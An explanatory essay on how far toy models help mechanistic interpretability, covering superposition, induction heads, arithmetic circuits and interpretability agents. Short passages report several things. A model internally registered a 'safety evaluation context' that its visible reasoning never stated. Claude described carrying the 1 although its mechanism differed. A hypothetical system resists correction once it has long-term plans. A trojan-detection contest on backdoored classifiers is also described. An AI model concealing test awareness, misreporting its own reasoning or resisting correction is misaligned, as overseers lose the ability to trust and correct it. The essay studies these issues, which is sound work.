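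Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out most of what this network did but did not recover the program. They argued that recovering it was infeasible because the network had never learned it. For each input number, the network stores how far that number shifts its internal activity in two directions. It adds the shifts from *x* and *y* and outputs 1 only if the total passes a threshold in both directions. In effect, the network had memorised its training data in compressed form and gave new pairs the same labels as nearby pairs. Four lists of 114 numbers reproduced about 91.5% of its outputs.

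Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He had suspected that selected tasks misled people about what networks are like inside, and this network seemed to confirm it. If networks mostly interpolate between examples, researchers should not expect to find neat algorithms like the one for modular addition. He therefore expected little progress in thoroughly explaining realistic models on tasks that nobody had selected for the purpose.

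Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had wanted to know what the network was doing and had mostly found out. They doubted that the original program would help anyone predict the network's behaviour, and they did not think interpretability had lost anything. Knowing what the network does seems the better standard for safety, because a company that wants to know whether a model is dangerous needs to know what the model computes, not a rule it failed to learn. But a version of Casper's worry still applies, because a person can check an explanation made of 456 numbers but can't easily use it to predict what the network will do in a new situation. The equivalent explanation of a large model could be far too long to read at all.

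Two networks are a tiny sample, and Casper described both as completely toy. Still, he had not expected anyone to solve them so well or so soon, and several others who tried got stuck. The result is more informative than another success on a task chosen by the people who solved it.

### What the defenders say

Casper ended his account of the challenges by saying that future ones should not be toy problems. A commenter objected that toy problems take fewer resources, are open to more people, and let researchers isolate one part of a difficulty. Researchers can also use them to try methods that don't yet work well enough to justify a large investment, and later discard those that fail to scale. This last point assumes that toy problems are good at separating promising methods from bad ones, which depends on how often they mislead.

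Another commenter on Casper's series pointed out that, in the history of science, toy problems have often led to theories that solved real ones. Casper didn't dispute this, but he answered that toy problems in interpretability are fundamentally more tractable than real ones. He compared the work to having people write and study simple algorithms by hand as part of a plan to make computers write programs. He also thought that after about six years, research on circuits should have been moving towards tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives, and he saw no clear sign that it was.

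Filan suggested that researchers could use toy problems to learn what kinds of structure make a small network explainable, then build or train larger networks to have that structure, so that nobody would need to analyse the large networks by hand. Casper liked this and thought the safety community had neglected it, though he expected such networks to perform somewhat worse. Filan also questioned whether researchers need a complete hypothesis. Type checkers catch certain programming mistakes without determining what a program is for, and a similar tool for networks might flag parts that deserve a closer look. Casper was enthusiastic but couldn't think of good existing examples.

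Casper agrees that the field needs exploratory work, including work on toy models, but objects to it taking up most of the effort. He told Filan that he wanted a mix of exploratory and applied work, and that he emphasised applications because the field had leaned too far towards basic understanding. He also argued that very capable AI might arrive soon, and that trying to use a finding gives a clearer signal of progress than exploring further.

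In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field against most of the common criticisms but urges researchers to study problems that matter instead of only toy ones. Potts also concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer, and gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, as far as the public knows without needing to find a circuit.

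Casper and his colleagues followed the toy challenges with a competition on a more realistic problem, using a photograph classifier with 12 implanted trojans. Entrants had to produce images that would help people recognise the triggers in a multiple-choice test with eight options. With the best existing method, people had chosen correctly 49% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists four successful entries when the competition closed in March 2024, one of which set a new record by fine-tuning a generator of images that fool the network. This approach produces a usable hypothesis about a fault without a circuit-level account of the network. It also suggests a weakness in Casper's claim about complex failures, because a trigger can be hard to find but simple to describe, even when the network around it is not.

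### Can machines supply the hypotheses?

In 2023, Casper thought that automating hypothesis generation was the only kind of mechanistic interpretability work the safety community should prioritise. He predicted to Filan that automation would become central, and said people could hold him to it. Language-model agents can now do some of this work, but researchers have so far tested them mostly on the kind of simple mechanism he complained about.

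*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 test cases built from small transformers that do tasks such as counting and sorting, and whose workings are known by design. An agent receives a circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it makes observations, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries another.

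The best of four language models assigned 79% of the components to the correct category out of five. Always choosing the most common category would have scored 44%. The best score for describing the overall task was 83%, but descriptions of what individual components do scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The team also tested the agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of the circuit's ten components.

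The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses, and more often went wrong afterwards, by planning incomplete tests, writing code that didn't run, or leaving a hypothesis unresolved. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This partly answers Casper, who had thought that forming hypotheses was the hard part and that testing them was tractable. But someone had already located the circuit for the agents, it contained about two components on average, and the networks had been built to carry out short, readable programs. A person could also come up with good hypotheses under those conditions.

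Circuits from real language models pose a different problem, because an agent may have already read the answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent proposed three to five hypotheses at a time and chose its own experiments, using about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations looked competitive with the published ones. But the researchers found evidence that the model had memorised at least one of the published results and could infer others from superficial clues. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single step, did about as well. The agent's score therefore doesn't show that it learned much from its experiments.

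Some of the human explanations were doubtful as well. Researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. A benchmark that treats the experts' answers as the truth could therefore mark an agent wrong for a correct answer. Networks with planted programs avoid both problems, so toy models have a new use as tests for automated researchers. But passing such a test doesn't show whether an agent could explain a mechanism nobody designed.

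Experiments seem to help more in explaining a single feature, a property of the input that a network represents internally. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose competing explanations and test them on prompts written to distinguish between them. On Google's Gemma-2 models, this produced better explanations than asking for a label in a single step. But labeling a feature is a smaller achievement than explaining a whole computation, and *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that most successful explanations of computations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

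Anthropic has taken another route with natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into English. One module describes the activity, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) describes how Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and refused. Its visible reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the translated activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the method detected signs that the model suspected a test more than 5% of the time, though in most of them the model hardly ever said so.

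This is a hypothesis about a safety-relevant question in a frontier model, and no one had to guess it from a simple task. It is still only a hypothesis, because a description can allow the activity to be reconstructed without being true in every detail. It also covers only what the model represents, not how it computes its answer. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* proposes a system that would turn an expert's question into explicit hypotheses about a model's internals, test them, and correct the fault. In 2026 this was a research agenda, and the experiments had not yet been done.

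## What can a toy model teach that a large model cannot?

Nobody has a complete list of the features that a large language model represents. If one of its neurons responds to both legal citations and soup recipes, researchers can't easily tell whether the network has stored two features in the same place or one feature that people don't recognise. When they train a small network on invented data, they know the features because they chose them.

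In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used such data to study superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with each other as a result. Researchers already suspected that superposition explained why so many neurons in language models respond to unrelated things, but the team knew of no clear demonstration that it occurs in trained networks. Superposition matters for safety because a complete list of a model's features would help people check that none of them serves to deceive or manipulate users. Inspecting neurons one at a time won't produce that list if features share neurons.

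### Five features in two dimensions

The toy network receives a list of *n* numbers, *x*, in which each number stands for one feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The team chose sparse features because real ones seem to be sparse. Most words in a text, for instance, don't refer to Martin Luther King. The network compresses the *n* numbers into a shorter list of *m* numbers, *h*, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

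*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

*W* is a table of parameters with one column per feature. The column for feature *i*, *W*ᵢ, is that feature's direction in the smaller space, and multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ measures how far *h* points along each direction. The network then adds a bias *b*, one adjustable number per feature, and the ReLU function replaces every negative result with zero. If two features have perpendicular directions, neither affects the other's output. Otherwise, the interference from feature *j* adds *W*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ times the value of feature *j* to the output for feature *i*.

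Training reduces the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one, weighted by how important each feature is (*I*ᵢ):

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, the best such a network can do is give each of the *m* most important features its own dimension and drop the rest, because representing any extra feature would add more error through interference than it removed. With the ReLU, negative interference becomes zero, so two features can point in opposite directions without causing error when only one is active. A negative bias can also remove small amounts of positive interference.

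In the team's first demonstration, the network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. With dense features, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon is simple enough to check by hand. Its corners, labelled A to E in order, represent directions of length 1. Neighbours are 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is 0.309, so an active feature adds 0.309 to each neighbour's output. Corners that aren't neighbours are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.809. A bias of −0.309 cancels the interference between neighbours exactly. If only A is active, with a value of 1, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691, and every other output is zero.

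When A and C are both active, A's output is 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU sets to zero. The same happens to C. B lies between them and receives interference from both, so its output is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309, even though B is inactive.

| Active features | Output A | Output B | Output C | Output D | Output E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
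| A and C | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers the five pairs of neighbours perfectly and loses the other five pairs, so this arrangement works well only for features that rarely occur together. To show how rare is rare enough, the next table gives the average squared error per input for the three arrangements. In this example, all five features matter equally, each is either 0 or 1, and they occur independently. For an ignored feature, the network always outputs that feature's average value.

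| How often each feature is active | Two stored, three ignored | Four in opposite pairs, one ignored | Five in a pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **0.750** | 1.250 | 1.469 |
| 20% | 0.480 | **0.320** | 0.366 |
| 10% | 0.270 | 0.130 | **0.124** |
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.010 | **0.006** |

Although this calculation simplifies the toy model further, the best arrangement changes in the same order as in the trained network, and at matching levels of sparsity. When features are active half the time, 81% of inputs contain at least two of them. When features are active 1% of the time, only about 0.1% of inputs do, so collisions almost never add to the network's error.

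### What else the small network showed

Elhage and colleagues then reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. There are three natural solutions: store only the first feature, store only the second, or point them in opposite directions and lose both whenever they occur together. The team varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, and trained ten networks at each setting. The trained networks switched abruptly from one solution to another, roughly where the team had predicted by calculating the loss directly. The problem was small enough for Tom McGrath of DeepMind to solve the case without biases exactly, and he found a fourth solution that the team had missed, in which both features get the same direction.

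Larger versions turned out to be surprisingly orderly. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the team measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

*D*ᵢ = ‖*W*ᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(*Ŵ*ᵢ · *W*ⱼ)²

Here *Ŵ*ᵢ is *W*ᵢ scaled to length 1. For a corner of the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.309)² + 2(0.809)² = 2.5, so *D* is 0.4, which is two dimensions divided equally among five features. The features clustered at particular fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/4 for tetrahedra, although the team had expected a smooth spread of values. These shapes resemble the solutions to an old physics problem, how to place electrons on a sphere so that they stay as far apart as possible.

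To study how networks compute with features, not just store them, the team also trained networks to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Each neuron handled a single feature when the features were dense and a mixture when they were extremely sparse. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons handled one feature and others handled several, often within the same network, as people also find in large models.

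Researchers at Redwood Research and OpenAI, as well as McGrath, soon reproduced the basic results. Redwood found that the boundaries between solutions look quite different if another function replaces the ReLU as the filter, so these details depend on the design of the toy. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) adapts the network to study why larger models perform better. Its version has 1,000 features and adjusts the amount of superposition through weight decay, a standard setting that controls how strongly training shrinks parameters.

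The toy model also clarified what a remedy for superposition would have to do. Researchers could either train models without it or search an ordinary model's internal activity for the directions that correspond to features. Elhage and colleagues thought both approaches would be achievable in their small networks but very difficult in a large language model. The second approach led to sparse autoencoders.

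### Showing that something can happen

These toy results don't prove that a given large model uses superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition, and the mixture of clean and mixed neurons, probably occurred in real networks. They were much less sure about the geometry, parts of which seemed "too elegant to be true". They noted some agreement with real models such as InceptionV1, an image classifier whose later layers have more mixed neurons than earlier ones and plausibly detect rarer things. But the increase in mixed neurons was already known and could have other explanations.

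In the philosophy of science, *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) divides toy models into two groups according to whether they are based on a well-confirmed theory. A model of one planet orbiting the Sun, for example, is based on Newtonian mechanics. It is false because it leaves out the other planets, but astronomers can use the theory to add them back and calculate how much difference they make. An *embedded* toy model like this one can explain how a phenomenon actually comes about.

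Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is an *autonomous* toy model, meaning that it isn't based on such a theory. Two kinds of agents start at random positions on a grid, and an agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After a few rounds the grid is segregated, which shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist attitudes. The model can't show that Chicago became segregated this way, because it leaves out income, education and many other factors that may have mattered, and no theory predicts what adding them would change. Reutlinger and colleagues call this a how-possibly explanation.

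By this test the superposition model is autonomous. No established theory of neural networks can be used to work out what happens to the pentagon when the features are correlated and the network has 96 layers and is trained to predict text. But unlike Schelling's agents, which aren't people, the toy network is a real example of what it models. It is a neural network, and ordinary training produced the superposition in it. The team therefore showed that superposition happens in some neural networks, though how far the result extends remains open.

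Simple counting supports part of the argument for large models. GPT-2 small represents each of its roughly 50,000 tokens with 768 numbers and can still tell them apart, so it must pack many tokens into few dimensions. This is compression, which is also the subject of the main toy model. It is harder to establish whether networks routinely compute new features using fewer neurons than features, and this was still in dispute in 2026.

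Reutlinger and colleagues argue that how-possibly explanations are useful. Sometimes they can correct a mistaken belief about what is possible, such as the belief that segregation had to result from racism. A toy model can also be a starting point for a better one. In one model of incomes, two agents meet, pool all their money and divide it at random, which gives roughly the right overall distribution. Economists and physicists then let the agents save some of their money, and the model fit real data better.

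Realistic models can also be harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström modelled youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people whose characteristics came from demographic records. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp this model well enough to understand unemployment through it. The problem is worse with a large language model, which reproduces its own behaviour perfectly but explains none of it. *Talk about toy models* argues that simple models can serve important purposes without even representing a real system.

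### Nanda's case for small models

In late 2022 Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the modular-addition network, published a long list of open problems for newcomers to interpretability, many of which involved toy models. He accepted the objection that people ultimately care about very large models, but gave two reasons for starting with small ones.

The first was that some circuits recur. If networks of different sizes learn the same mechanism, as they seemed to with induction heads, then someone who finds it in a two-layer model knows what to look for in a bigger one. The second was that people can learn from toy models how to reverse-engineer networks, including which concepts help and which tools mislead. He was less certain of this. Work on tiny transformers had greatly improved his understanding of attention in general, but some techniques that worked well in toy models did worse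 elsewhere. He guessed that the lessons carry over well enough to justify significant exploration, provided that people keep testing whether they do.

He thought that probably none of the trigonometry from the modular-addition network would turn up in other problems, and he was less excited about small arithmetic and sorting tasks than about some other problems on his list. He wanted people to copy the procedure, which was to take something puzzling about real models, find the simplest system that still shows it, work out what that system does, and check whether the explanation holds in the real models. This procedure requires a toy model to share a particular puzzle with larger models. A network that sorts short lists may be good practice, but without such a puzzle it gives researchers no explanation to check in larger models.

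Nanda thought toy models were hard to work with, though newcomers tend to assume they are the easy option. Choosing the right toy is difficult, and he had seen several projects fail at that stage, including one of his own. When he first tried to build a superposition model, he put the ReLU on the compressed layer instead of on the output. The results looked interesting, but the network had learned a large positive bias that kept the compressed numbers above zero, so the ReLU did nothing, and a large negative bias on the output to cancel the first one. He had left out the ReLU on the output, the filter that makes superposition worthwhile. He advised studying real language models first to get some idea of what a toy must preserve.

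### When the missing part matters

Nanda could recognise his mistake because he could compare the toy with another version of it. Researchers often have no such comparison. In an online exchange about the state of alignment research, one participant said that researchers usually use toys so that they can explain each aspect of a system separately and combine the explanations later. He argued that this sometimes makes the behaviour harder to explain. If the toy lacks a part that the real system depends on, researchers may need an elaborate theory to account for behaviour that would follow trivially if they put the part back.

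The other participant thought minds are especially likely to be like this. Several elements of a mind can each take or veto actions, and make or veto changes to the mind itself. Someone who studies a system with only one or two of these elements may get the overall dynamics completely wrong. For example, a system that readily accepts correction might resist it once it also has long-term plans that the correction would disrupt. If this view is right, studying the parts separately, however accurately, would not explain the whole.

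A researcher interested in the mathematics of interpretability raised a version of this worry about the superposition model, remarking that it is a toy neural network but not a toy version of the hard part of the problem, which is how an intelligent agent thinks. He still wanted mathematicians to be free to pursue whatever questions about superposition they found most interesting, because the early stages of a rigorous theory needn't resemble its eventual subject.

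The exchange began with a complaint that alignment researchers neglect what mathematicians call an obstruction, a result that shows in advance why a whole class of methods must fail. Terence Tao explains the idea in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao* with an example about fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water flows, and nobody has proved whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point. Tao couldn't answer this for the real equations, so he changed them. He switched off some of the ways energy passes from large eddies to small ones, kept the total energy conserved, and proved that this artificial fluid blows up. A proof that real water never blows up must therefore use some property that the artificial fluid lacks. Many attempted proofs had relied on little more than viscosity and the conservation of energy, and Tao's example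 showed why they could not succeed.

Tao's fluid is a deliberately unrealistic toy, but it was useful without its behavior having to transfer to real fluids. The superposition model can be useful in the same way. Suppose a company argues that its model has no feature for deceiving users, because staff inspected every neuron and found none devoted to deception. In the sparsest of the absolute-value networks, no neuron is devoted to a single feature, yet the network handles many features. Inspecting neurons one by one is therefore not a sound method in general, and the company would have to explain what makes its own model different. This may be the least disputable kind of lesson a toy can offer, though it only shows what won't work.

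The same fluid problem shows how much depends on what a simplification removes. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved in the 1960s that the equations never blow up in two dimensions. In September 2026 an AI system proved that they can in three dimensions, as OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced. So the two-dimensional toy gives the wrong answer for three dimensions, while Tao's artificial fluid gives the right one despite looking far stranger. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes another simplification, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity and served as an intermediate step.

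Tao can explain why a two-dimensional fluid is a misleading model of a three-dimensional one. In two dimensions, viscosity, which calms the flow, stays about as strong at small scales as the motion that concentrates energy. In three dimensions, it becomes much weaker than that motion. Alignment researchers have no comparable account of which forces in a mind must stay in balance, so they can't tell whether a toy model is misleading like the two-dimensional fluid or informative like the artificial one.

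### Blocks worlds

Early AI research relied heavily on toys. At MIT around 1970, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed commands and answered questions about blocks and pyramids shown on a screen. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of such work, recalls in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998) that people hoped to duplicate human intelligence by building larger and larger worlds of this kind. Marvin Minsky, he says, expected AI research to solve the problem within a generation.

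Ease wasn't the only reason Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert chose blocks. Their *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* explains that blocks and children's stories were better suited than puzzles and games to studying language, vision and common sense. They had already moved away from the easiest problems and picked a toy that seemed to contain the hard problem in miniature.

According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, critics of early AI repeatedly argued that success on easy problems gave no reason to expect the methods to work on the complexity of the real world. The mathematician James Lighthill, reviewing the field in the early 1970s, blamed much of the disappointment on combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of ways to group the items a program knows about. Five items can be put in order in 120 ways, ten in about 3.6 million,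 and fifteen in about 1.3 trillion. A program that tries every order can therefore work well with five blocks and still be impractical with fifteen.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought a deeper obstacle was the background of common sense that people rely on in everyday thinking. A program could manage in a world of blocks because it needed almost no common sense there, and it would need hardly any more in a larger world of blocks. In their view, enlarging the toy could not restore the essential part it had lost. Later events largely support them. Today's language models cope with everyday conversation, but they learned to do so from enormous amounts of ordinary text, not from larger toy worlds.

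Defenders of toy models can reply that nobody knows which parts are essential until someone tries leaving them out. The other half of the brothers' history supports this, because in it people trusted a toy's failure too much. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, early neural networks that learned to classify patterns. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons can't compute certain simple properties without an impractically large number of components. One is parity, whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even.

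The difficulty already appears with two points. Suppose a unit multiplies the points by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold *t*. To detect an odd number of lit points, it must fire when either point is lit alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must both be greater than *t*. It must not fire when neither is lit, so *t* can't be negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than *t*, so any weights that meet these conditions make the unit wrongly fire when both points are lit. Adding one hidden unit that fires only when both points are lit solves the problem. If the output unit gives each point a weight of 1 and subtracts twice the hidden unit's signal, the totals become 0, 1, 1 and 0, and any threshold between 0 and 1 gives the right answer.

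The theorems were correct about the toy model but did not cover networks with one more layer, which Rosenblatt had already begun to study. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would be "sterile", though they called this an intuitive judgement and considered testing it an important research problem. Almost everyone in AI treated the question as settled. By 1970 Rosenblatt's funding had run out, and only a few people, among them Stephen Grossberg, James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen, went on to work on the problem.

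## Which findings from small networks have held in large ones?

Few AI researchers in the 1970s checked whether the limits of single-layer perceptrons also applied to deeper networks. Interpretability researchers can check their toy findings more easily, because others have already trained larger models and published the parameters. Interpretability researchers have checked in several well-known cases, with mixed results.

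Several things can carry over from a small network to a large one: a concept, such as superposition; a mechanism, if similar parts of the large model carry out the same steps; a method; or a measured quantity that comes out about the same in both. Any of these can transfer without the others, so the claim that a finding "scaled" is vague unless the writer says which of them did.

### Induction heads

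The induction head is the usual example of a toy finding that held up. Researchers at Anthropic discovered it in two-layer, attention-only transformers. It relies on a previous-token head in the first layer, which stores at every position the token that came just before. In the sequence "red kite blue red", with each word as one token, the position of "kite" stores "red".

| Position | Token | Stored by the previous-token head |
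|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing |
| 2 | kite | red |
| 3 | blue | kite |
| 4 | red | blue |

At position 4, the model has to predict the next token. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the current token, "red", with the entries in the last column and finds a match at position 2. It attends to that position and copies the token there, which makes the model more likely to output "kite". The circuit needs two layers because a head in an earlier layer must write the entries before the induction head can use them. The circuit works for any tokens, so researchers can find induction heads by giving a model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, and recording which heads attend, during the copy, to the token that followed the current token's first appearance.

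Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for such heads in 34 transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. They suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. In every model with at least two layers, this advantage grew abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (At 0.4 nats, the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times the probability at position 500 that it gets at position 50.) Induction heads formed in the same period. In one-layer models they never formed, and in-context learning barely developed.

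"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports two experiments that went beyond correlation. The first changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the job of the two-head circuit, and one-layer models then acquired in-context learning too. The second disabled attention heads one at a time in small models. In those with only attention layers, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads. The second experiment was not run on the full-scale models. The evidence there consists of examples, such as a head in the 13-billion-parameter model that fits the definition of an induction head and also helps to translate between English, French and German.

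Casper objected in 2023 that Olsson and colleagues had studied induction heads directly in small models but had relied mostly on correlation and analogy in large ones. He was right, and they had said much the same themselves. They graded their evidence that induction heads perform most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large ones. The alternative they found most compelling was that large models have room for other circuits, which could form at the same time and contribute more to in-context learning.

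Something close to this alternative turned out to be true. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. When a prompt contains examples such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short", the output of function-vector heads comes to represent the task, here giving the opposite. If researchers add that output to the model's activity on a prompt without useful examples, the model often still does the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had already reported that some of these heads don't behave like induction heads on repeated random text.

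Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing their output with its average, then tested each model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. At first, removing induction heads seemed to hurt performance substantially. But heads with high induction scores tend to have fairly high function-vector scores too, and vice versa, so the researchers repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm, and the gap widened as models grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so studying only that model would have given a misleading picture of the others.

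The two teams measured different things, so this doesn't simply refute the 2022 result. On the earlier measure, which compares a model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th, induction heads still matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrinks with size. Large models do contain heads that continue repeated sequences, but the claim about their importance did not hold for learning a task from examples, which is what most people mean by in-context learning.

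The induction heads found in small models may also be an early stage in the development of more complex heads in larger ones. In Pythia, a family of open models released in several sizes, induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that the simpler induction heads help a model learn function-vector heads. To test this, researchers would have to prevent induction heads from forming during training and see whether function-vector heads still appear.

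The steps inside the circuit can vary too. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has a second kind of induction head. For this kind, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The induction head then attends to the next position. Both kinds would count as induction heads in a test on repeated random text, although they reach the answer differently.

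### When a head forms, and where

If two networks can do the same thing in different ways, researchers need to decide what counts as finding "the same" circuit again. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which circuits can correspond:

- function: what they do
- position: which layer they are in
- development: when in training they form
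- relations: which other parts they work with
- configuration: which region or structure of the network's parameters they correspond to

Trott examined the position and development of heads that attend to the previous token, which make up half of the induction circuit. Trott used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size, each with a different random starting point. At 16 stages of training, Trott fed the models sentences from ten English stories and measured how much of each head's attention went from a token to the one before it.

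Heads of this kind consistently emerged at around step 1,000, or about two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the runs accounted for 95% of the variation. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads put more attention on the previous token. The heads' location was much less regular than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

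The time at which the heads appeared therefore carried over better than their location, so a paper that names the particular heads in a circuit may not describe even the same model trained again. But Trott chose an easy case, with a simple kind of head, identical training data and no model above 410 million parameters. The study also defined the heads by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to a model's predictions, although Trott thinks function is the one respect in which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing.

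### Addition

Some of the trigonometry in Nanda's modular-addition network also appears in language models, though he had expected that probably none of it would turn up in other problems. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers below 100. The models represent a number partly as a point on a line, which tracks its size, and partly as points on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The researchers call this combination a helix.

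The sum 36 + 59 shows why circles are useful even for ordinary addition, where totals don't wrap around. On the circle that repeats every ten numbers, each unit is 36°, so 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, the same direction as 180°, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every hundred, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, the position of 95. The number 195 has the same position on that circle but a different one on the line.

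Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use this structure by replacing the internal activity for a number with the values their helix predicted. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the helix restored about 86% as much of the preference for the right answer as the real activity did, compared with 37% for a polynomial with the same number of terms. They also found that attention heads bring the two numbers together at the end of the prompt, neurons in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

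They could not show how those neurons compute the third helix from the other two. They suspect the neurons use the trigonometric identities found in the toy network, but they could not isolate that step, and they say Nanda's team had not isolated it in the toy network either. They also think the clock method may be only one of several that a model uses together.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, from the same year, describes this step differently. The researchers found that when the model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the total as roughly 92 and another works out the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the pathways give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do.

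The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no sums. In one academic citation, Claude had to predict the year a journal published volume 36. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the correct answer, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses the mechanism outside arithmetic exercises, which researchers could not have found by studying a network trained only to add.

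The two accounts overlap more than their descriptions suggest. Claude's last-digit pathway serves the same function as the circle that repeats every ten numbers, and its rough estimate serves part of the function of the line. The accounts differ on whether a model combines two digits by rotating or by looking up the result, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not observe. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports a different arrangement across a range of models, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes a wider dispute over whether language models add with an algorithm or with what one group of researchers calls a "bag of heuristics".

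### Six months after August

Language models also answer questions that resemble the toy task. Finding the month six months after August, for example, requires adding on a clock with 12 positions. Researchers already knew that language models represent the months in a circle, so the obvious guess from the toy network is that the model rotates August halfway around it.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this guess on Llama-3.1-8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild* and found it was wrong. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February in later layers. They showed this by copying part of the model's internal activity from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied it from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model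 tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. On a circle of 12 months, 14 and 2 are the same point, so a model that had only rotated around the circle could not have produced 14.

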